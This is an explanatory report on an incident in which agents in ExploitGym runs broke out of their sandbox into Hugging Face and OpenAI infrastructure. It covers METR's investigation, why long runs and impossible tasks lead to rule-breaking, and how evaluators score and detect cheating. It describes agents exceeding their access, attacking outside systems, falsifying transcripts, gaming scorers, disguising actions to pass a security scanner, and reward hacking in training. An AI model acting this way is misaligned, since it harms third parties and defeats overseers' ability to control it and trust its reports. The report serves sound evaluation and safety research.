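OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to another break-in by agents in ExploitGym runs, this time into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the staff began shutting the test down. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, 24 days after the June alert.

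### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

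On their first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found a certain or likely author for 99. METR estimates that this set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

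In the larger set, the investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of at least one command or its output. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated falsification.

METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. It also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which it did not see before publication. The account of May and June therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own investigation. METR saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt.

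There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR did not catch any of them lying, but could not rule it out. The investigators had no access to the research model.

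OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report states otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

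### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. In its August report, it still described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a judge would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to make a flag appear legitimate. Some hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, or the scorer's code. The test had no judge, so any of them could have passed by submitting the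 flag it already had.

METR's figures on motives come from an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The main motive was to understand or gain access to the scorer for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. When the analysis allowed several motives per agent, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate because a transcript could also reveal how the scorer worked.

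METR's explanation is more convincing than OpenAI's because it explains why agents that could already produce the right flag kept searching. OpenAI published its first explanation only a day after finding evidence that linked its agents to the attack. But the two explanations differ mainly in emphasis, since most of the agents seem to have pursued both goals. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just looking for anything useful.

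OpenAI's account also changed between July and August. In its July statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that its security team had discovered the activity. In its August report, it added that agents had already reached the internet from its research environment in May, and that staff had let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert in June. OpenAI initially described the research model as a "pre-release model", but clarified a week later that it had never planned to release the model.

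### Where the compute went

ExploitGym was meant to measure whether an agent could turn a given flaw into a working attack on a given target. In the first hours of the main board, most messages were about valid solutions, although the agents were not supposed to help one another. By 10 July, most were about ways to deceive the scorer. Agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify their transcripts or interfere with scoring. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files related to the attack on Hugging Face.

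The number of messages is only a rough guide to how the agents spent their compute. It also doesn't cover the agents that never used the board, which were the great majority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had harder tasks and used more reasoning tokens.

Many of the agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A few held back from particular actions. For example, when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had gained access to, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But such objections rarely stopped agents from continuing the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts for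 agents that had thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

It is unclear how the agents' efforts affected their scores. Many runs ended suddenly on 12 July, probably before the agents had submitted an answer, and METR did not closely examine what the other agents submitted when their budgets ran out.

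## Why longer runs lead to more attempts to get around restrictions

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of circumstances: some tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The size of the compute budget explains only part of this, because a large budget gives an agent time to look for a way around a restriction but not a reason to. Most of the evidence about what leads agents to look comes from comparisons that developers and evaluators made after something had gone wrong, and very little comes from experiments.

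### Reasoning effort and the message board

OpenAI's ExploitGym agents had different token budgets, so the company could compare them afterwards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and was not allowed to use the message board. For the research model behind most of the attack, the share of agents that found and used the board rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI says the incident was driven mainly by agents that used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort".

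Such a rise could occur even if agents behaved in the same way throughout a run. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of trying something out of bounds in each million tokens, however long it has been working. Its chance of at least one attempt in n million tokens is then

1 − 0.99^n,

which is 1% for 1 million tokens, about 10% for 10 million and about 63% for 100 million. An evaluator who counted the runs with at least one attempt would see a steep rise, although the agent was no more inclined to break the rules at the end than at the start. To find out whether agents change course, evaluators need to know how often attempts occur per token, early and late in a run. OpenAI's comparison gives the share of agents that took part, which cannot settle this.

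OpenAI says that agents often used more out-of-bounds methods as their runs went on, and METR describes one such change in detail. The agent that started the main message board noticed early on that it could leave entries on the shared package server, and it tested whether this could help it cheat. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its assigned flaw could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the relevant data. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the server, and it left a message asking them for help. The agent had been looking for a way to cheat for hours, but it turned to other agents only after giving up on the intended solution.

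Agents also took their remaining budget into account. One reasoned that it had enough left to do exploratory work for the benefit of others. Agents close to the end of their budgets had little to lose, and other agents recruited them for experiments that could ruin the recruits' runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up for such an experiment, then agreed because it thought its prospects were "already near zero". Similar calculations sometimes led to restraint. Another agent dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring because it estimated that the plan would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20%. These are the agents' written reasons, which may not fully explain what they did.

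Agents influenced each other, which makes OpenAI's comparison harder to interpret. An agent that ran for longer was more likely to come across the board, where it read requests and encouragement from others. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face was not part of its task. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board therefore can't be counted as independent cases of an agent deciding to break the rules. If the first few had stopped, many of the others might never have had the opportunity to break them.

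### Tasks that no model had solved

Difficulty mattered at least as much as time. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The difference is larger than those two percentages suggest. If agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore

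(0.93D ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07D ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. D cancels out, so the result does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. But D cannot be larger than about 213, because 93% of it has to fit within the 198 unsolved tasks. At most about 15 of the other 700 tasks came up, which makes the ratio sensitive to small changes. Rounding in the 93% figure alone allows anything from 44 to 51.

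This association is strong, but it does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. An agent submits its answer and stops when it solves a task, but otherwise continues until its budget runs out. Suppose an agent can solve 78 of a test's 100 tasks, using 2 million tokens on each, and can never solve the other 22. Raising the cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the unsolved tasks' share of the compute from 22% to 88%. All the additional compute goes to tasks on which the intended approach has failed, so a few broken tasks can matter much more when budgets are large.

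A stuck agent's next step depends on the task. METR notes that ExploitGym's tasks involve flaws in existing software, so a stuck agent will often think of downloading another version of the program or looking up instructions online. In OpenAI's test, trying either one led agents to the package server, their only connection to anything outside their sandboxes. An agent stuck on a mathematics problem might have had less reason to examine the network.

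Like OpenAI's spreadsheet task of 8 May, one of AISI's hacking tasks was accidentally impossible, in this case because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leaked information, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Neither case shows how the same model would have behaved if the task had been solvable.

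An agent given an impossible task is also more likely to try to get around restrictions if it gains nothing by reporting that the task is impossible. In ExploitGym, only a flag counted as success, so an agent that correctly reported that the flaw it was given was unusable would have scored no better than one that made no effort. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident. It is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, agents could be given large budgets and impossible tasks without trying to get around restrictions, but OpenAI has not yet published a test of it.

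### What the models had learned in training

Agents differ in how they react to an obstacle, partly because of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a task is broken, only attempts that get around the fault can score, so training reinforces the workaround. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

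When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in the attack, it found several examples of agents getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. It considered whether this was allowed, concluded that it only needed to solve the task, and received a high reward.

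In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the post showed a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it had more control over the machine than OpenAI had intended, and used this to change the time directly. This agent also received a reward. It had produced the result the user asked for, which helps explain why a scoring program might not penalize what it did.

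In one of the training runs that produced the research model, OpenAI found that the model probed out of bounds more often as training went on, mainly by searching for hidden files or scoring code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing what the available tools would allow. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training models to work together through an official tool.

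The research model had also been trained in May and June, when agents could reach the internet and leave one another messages through the package server. This gave it an advantage in July that its token budget does not reflect. OpenAI had since rebuilt the server, but the model could still have learned that it was a promising place to look. In May, 18 days passed between an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet and the first known success. In July, agents succeeded in about three hours. The comparison is loose, because the tasks were different and the July agents had to find a new flaw, but it illustrates why the compute used in a test may understate the total search effort. A budget too small for a model starting from nothing may be enough for one that learned during training where to look.

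The evidence on training comes entirely from OpenAI, which looked through past training runs with monitoring tools it had improved after the incident. The company has not reported a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the broken tasks and rewarded workarounds. Rewarding workarounds very plausibly made them more common, since that is how reinforcement learning works. How much this contributed to the attack in July is unknown.

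#### Forgetting the rules

An agent can also break rules in a long run because it loses track of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model trained to remember them better followed them for longer. The training result is more informative than a comparison of long and short runs because OpenAI changed the training and saw a difference, though it published no figures.

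However, forgetting does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, because METR found that the agents discussed at length the rule about using the assigned flaw and put enormous effort into getting around it.

### Two cases with different obstacles

Agents have also abandoned the intended approach in tests unrelated to hacking. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 processed about 30 million tokens while searching for an answer in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself. It raised the possibility that such an oddly specific question came from a test, and also that the question had no answer. It then went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, after which it found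 the answer key and decrypted it.

The model succeeded at this on two questions. It tried the same approach on 16 others but ran into technical obstacles. In four cases, it stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable response. The long run is more consistent with agents changing strategy after repeated failure than with their having the same small chance of changing at every moment. But the model broke no rule, because Anthropic had not restricted how it could search.

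Anthropic ran the test with a single agent and with several agents working together. Unintended solutions occurred on 3 questions (0.24%) with one agent and on 11 (0.87%) with several. Anthropic gives these counts in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, after improving its method of detecting such cases. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. If both setups were equally prone to unintended solutions, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Even with more cases, the comparison would not isolate the effect of a larger budget, because several agents can also search more places at once.

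According to the system card, Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran the 11 questions from the multi-agent test. The agents answered 8 correctly, so they could solve most of the questions without the leaked answers they had originally found. Agents are more likely to search for a shortcut when a task is impossible, but they can also take one because they come across it before the intended solution.

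In an OpenAI test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the obstacle was a block on submitting finished work. OpenAI used an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and the model succeeded at the main task by finding a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. When the sandbox blocked access to GitHub, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work.

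According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped at that step, returning to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox. The hour therefore mattered only because this model kept working. The newer model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, and OpenAI did not test the effects of persistence and skill separately. Getting out of a sandbox is itself a hacking task, so an agent's ability to do it presumably also rises with compute.

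OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised its actions to get past the scanner. OpenAI then trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can interrupt it. In the several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards. This suggests that a model can complete long runs without breaking restrictions. But because OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring together, the result does not show how much more willing the model had become to stop by itself.

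### Why time and ability are not enough to predict it

In its hacking tests, AISI found no trend of more capable models breaking the rules more often, which suggests that rule-breaking is not simply a product of ability. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines other than the target, including the one they were running on, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer.

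These rates are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor misses some attempts. If more capable models are better at hiding what they do, a rising trend could look flat. AISI compared different models rather than different token budgets for the same model, so its finding does not contradict OpenAI's observation that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. A given model may break more rules in longer runs even if a more capable model breaks fewer rules in runs of the same length.

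Individual agents also responded differently to the same message board. Some joined in breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI quotes others that recognised what was happening and refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical".

#### The effect of instructions and software

The largest reported effect comes from preliminary experiments in which OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and software from its products, and attacks on outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the causes of the attack, because OpenAI deliberately changed the conditions and measured the same behaviour. It is good evidence that the setup makes a large difference. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which mattered more. OpenAI has not published the attack rates, the number of runs, or whether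 agents had the same token budget in both conditions. If the product software ended runs sooner, shorter runs would account for some of the improvement.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a very large test. One hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is seven, and a single agent found the login details that the others started from. But fewer agents would also have sent fewer messages and encouraged each other less, so the attack as a whole might have shrunk more than a hundredfold. An experiment on agents working separately cannot show which effect would be larger.

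The original ExploitGym prompt required agents to use the assigned flaw. This rule was about which solutions would count, whereas OpenAI's product instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. An agent that mainly aims to pass can respond to a scoring rule by trying to deceive the scorer, and many did. The rule, together with their mistaken belief about how OpenAI would enforce it, gave them a reason to continue after they had the correct flag.

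AISI considers missing instructions a potential contributing cause of another incident, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the AISI test, in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt specified which networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but it did not explain what they could do on the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. The agents could have completed the task without these actions.

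Agents sometimes go out of bounds without looking for a way around the restrictions. In a test by the security company Irregular, agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the simulation. The model exploited only a basic weakness, so a smaller token budget might not have prevented the break-in.

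#### What would separate the causes

Outside researchers have suggested experiments that would give clearer answers. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely, to help establish whether it knows that they do not want it to attack Hugging Face. If the model then attacked less often, that would be a sign that it already knew they did not want it to.

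Testing the effect of the budget itself would require a different design. Evaluators could give the same model the same instructions, assign it small and large budgets at random, and include both solvable and impossible tasks. They would also have to keep the agents from communicating and record when in each run the first out-of-bounds action occurred. If agents with impossible tasks broke the rules more often per token late in a run, and agents still making progress on solvable tasks did not, repeated failure would be a better explanation than time alone. If the rate per token stayed the same, longer runs would simply offer more opportunities to break the rules.

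Nobody can currently run either experiment on the research model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it.

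## How to score a run in which the agent broke the rules

An agent that breaks the rules of a test can still reach the right answer, and a scorer that checks only the answer, like OpenAI's in the ExploitGym runs, counts the run as a success. An evaluator who reads the transcript can correct the score later, but the transcript usually doesn't show whether an agent that took a shortcut could have solved the task without it.

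### What each scoring rule assumes

The evaluator can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. Suppose a test has n runs. In c of them the agent succeeds within the rules, and in r of them it gets a passing answer by breaking the rules. If it would have solved a fraction q of those r runs legitimately with the shortcut closed, the score the evaluator wants is

(c + qr) ÷ n.

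Counting the r runs as failures assumes q is 0, and counting them as successes assumes q is 1. Discarding them gives c ÷ (n − r), the same score the formula gives when q equals c ÷ (n − r). This assumes the agent would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as it did on the rest. The result always falls within the range set by the other two rules.

The true value of q depends on why the agent broke the rules. In Anthropic's rerun of 11 BrowseComp questions without the leaked answers, q was 8 out of 11, or about 73%. On an ExploitGym task whose assigned flaw nobody can exploit, q is 0. Rerunning the task with the shortcut closed is the most direct way to estimate q, but it uses another full compute budget, and the agent may find a different shortcut.

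The choice of rule can change a score substantially, even without a dramatic incident. In the original ExploitGym experiments, GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. Its score on the 898 tasks is 13.4% if those 90 count as failures, which is ExploitGym's rule, and 23.4% if they count as successes. Discarding those 90 runs gives 14.9%, close to the lower figure because the model failed most of its other runs.

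Some of these runs should arguably also count as successes. An agent that breaks into a program through an unassigned flaw has still shown hacking skill, whereas one that copies a published answer has shown very little. The formula treats both runs the same way, so evaluators need to report how the agent broke the rules as well as how often.

### The same test with a small and a large budget

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks with one run each, an agent with a small token budget solves 40 tasks legitimately and passes 2 more by breaking the rules. With a large budget, it solves 50 legitimately and passes 20 by breaking the rules.

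| Rule for the rule-breaking runs | Score with the small budget | Score with the large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 50% |
| Discard | 40.8% | 62.5% |
| Count as successes | 42% | 70% |

The large budget reduced under-elicitation, since the agent solved ten more tasks within the rules. It also widened the range of possible scores from 2 points to 20, so the improvement could be as small as 8 points (from 42% to 50%) or as large as 30 (from 40% to 70%).

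Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%. This model scores well below 60% with the small budget, but the results with the large budget don't settle whether it scores above 60%. An evaluator who used only the small budget would get a more precise answer, but it would describe an agent that ran out of tokens early.

Adding tasks would reduce the error due to chance but would not narrow the gap between the lowest and highest scores. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction with 100 tasks, and about 3 points with 1,000. But if the agent still passed a fifth of the tasks by breaking the rules, the gap would remain 20 points.

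Discarding rule-breaking runs biases the score if the agent breaks the rules mostly on the hardest tasks. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks are moderate and 40 are hard. With the large budget, the agent solves 45 of the moderate tasks and fails 15, all within the rules. On the hard tasks, it has 5 clean successes, 15 failures and 20 rule-breaking runs. Discarding those 20 runs leaves 60 moderate tasks and only 20 hard ones, so the remaining test is easier than the original.

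The evaluator can correct for this by looking at the hard tasks separately. The agent stayed within the rules in 20 of the hard runs and succeeded in 5 of them, or 25%. At that rate, it would have solved 5 of the 20 tasks on which it cheated, for a total score of 55% instead of 62.5%. Even 55% may be too high, because agents tend to look for a way around a task when they are stuck, so the tasks on which they cheat may be the hardest of the hard ones.

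### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a real evaluation produced a much wider range. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its own software tasks before OpenAI released the model. METR calculates the horizon at a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version METR calls "railfree", and the model's unedited written reasoning.

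METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software, though its summary gives no rate. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

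| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. When the runs that broke the rules are discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of such work.

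METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only the statistical uncertainty that remains after counting every cheating attempt as a failure. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether to count them that way, so both of the other estimates fall outside it.

#### Why the estimates are so far apart

Time horizons are especially sensitive to the scoring rule, because a few long tasks largely determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. On a logarithmic time scale, a straight line through those two points crosses 50% at eight hours. If counting cheating runs as successes raises the success rate on 16-hour tasks to 55%, the line falls only 5 points for each fourfold increase in task length and crosses 50% at 64 hours.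 A 15-point change on one group of tasks has multiplied the horizon by eight, making it far longer than any task in the test.

METR says that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved so many of the tasks that METR needed longer ones. Discarding the cheating runs made the shortage worse, because it left several informative long tasks with no data. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions cheating among apparently successful runs on long tasks, which matter most when estimating a long time horizon.

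Another assumption is that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming this. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. He found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His method gives better estimates from a given set of scores, but it cannot determine whether a cheating run should count as a success.

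#### What METR relied on instead

METR still had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met the framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

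This conclusion is plausible, because fully automating AI research is much harder than solving software tasks that take a person 11 hours. But the evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, and METR's summary does not explain how OpenAI had scored any cheating in them. The long-term trend is a reason to expect that a new model will be ordinary, but it can't be used to detect an exceptional one, which is part of the purpose of evaluating models before release.

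OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's summary. METR understood that the teams would check it for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

By November, METR was describing public models' abilities in AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

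### How evaluators find the rule-breaking runs

Every scoring rule depends on knowing which runs involved cheating. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example finds only 16 of the 20 rule-breaking runs. The other 4 are counted as clean successes, so even the strictest rule, which counts detected cheating as failure, gives a score of 54% instead of 50%. That rule therefore guarantees a lower bound only if the evaluator finds every rule-breaking run.

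#### Reading the transcripts

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though it cannot rule out missed cases.

Manual review becomes impractical as runs get longer. A transcript of 3 million tokens contains roughly 2 million words, which would take a person more than 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a random sample of transcripts takes less time but can easily miss rare behaviour. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 10.

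In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest sampling more selectively, for example by starting with runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, or with models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The guide, whose contributors include staff at AISI, CAISI and METR, also describes a case in which review uncovered a score that was too low. A model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and the transcripts showed that it had sometimes refused to carry out important steps. A search for typical refusal phrases found only a few of these refusals, because the model worded them in many ways.

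#### Automated monitors

Evaluators increasingly use other AI models to review transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several reviewer models receive the transcript, the original score, a list of known forms of cheating with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI averages the ratings and counts an average of at least 5 as a detection.

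To develop the system, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the results and refine the instructions. Information about the intended solution helped considerably, particularly on capture-the-flag tasks, where organisers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut. Human reviewers confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, which protects against false alarms, but they did not check every transcript that the system had passed as clean.

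AISI estimated how often its monitor misses cheating by testing it on examples that people had already identified. This check is useful, but it can't measure how often the monitor misses cheating that people also overlook. Dubois and colleagues note that AI reviewers detect explicit signs of cheating better than subtle ones, so the missed cases may well include the most sophisticated.

A monitor also has to be running. OpenAI had invested heavily in automated monitoring of written reasoning before July, but did not apply it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight and found it very effective at flagging the activity. Because the developers had already studied this incident, the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would work on the next one.

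#### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Asking the agent whether it cheated takes little effort, but the answer is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted to an action but said that it was allowed. AISI thinks the models may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed, in which case better instructions could help. Reviewers can follow up on anything the agent admits, but they have little reason to count a run as clean just because it denies cheating.

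A model's written reasoning can reveal cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. But AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

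Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, with no written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human about 15 to 40 minutes. Such a model could plan a simple shortcut without writing the plan in its transcript, although its actions would still appear there.

The record of actions may not be fully reliable either. METR could not rule out that agents in the July incident had altered their transcripts undetected. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately see.

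A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. In its June evaluation, METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. About two weeks later, some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's record of catching misbehaviour in ordinary internal use was a poor guide to how quickly it would catch misbehaviour in a test without the same monitoring.

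### What CAISI recommends

CAISI's advice draws on a search of its old transcripts. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the figures were 0.1% for looking up the solution and 0.2% for gaming the automatic checks. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws.

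CAISI found loopholes in several of its 15 CVE-Bench tasks that more than one model had used to produce the required effect without exploiting the assigned flaw. Because these runs were concentrated on a few tasks, discarding them would remove much of the evidence about those tasks and little of the evidence about the rest.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, for instance, every model in one comparison tried at least once to guess a flag, and none guessed correctly. Evaluators have to treat these attempts differently from successful cheating. Suppose that 20 of the 30 failed runs in the invented large-budget test contained an unsuccessful attempt to cheat. If the evaluator discarded these along with the 20 runs in which cheating succeeded, the score would be 50 out of 60, or 83%. That is higher than the 70% the agent would get if its successful cheating counted as solving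 the task. CAISI's reviewer models avoid this problem by using a separate label for cheating that directly led to a solution.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators may be able to find and discard cheating runs by hand when they are rare. It suggests adding an AI judge that automatically marks these runs as failures when cheating is common and affects many tasks. The invented example supports treating the two cases differently, because discarding rule-breaking runs instead of failing them changes the score by less than a point when there are 2 such runs, but by 12.5 points when there are 20.

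Automatic failure is a sensible rule for comparing commercial models, because it means a model gains nothing by cheating. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards, so the evaluator also needs to know how high the true score might be. Publishing the numbers of clean successes, rule-breaking successes and failures would let readers calculate the score under all three scoring rules.

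CAISI also recommends preventing the problem by fixing tasks and stating the rules clearly. Its old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up any more information about a flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the program's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt allows this but still forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks, and it states that solutions bypassing the assigned flaw will count as failures. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from the automated reviewers. Clear rules make violations easier to judge, but evaluators still have to enforce them. OpenAI's ExploitGym prompt contained a rule similar to CAISI's, and many agents tried to get around it.

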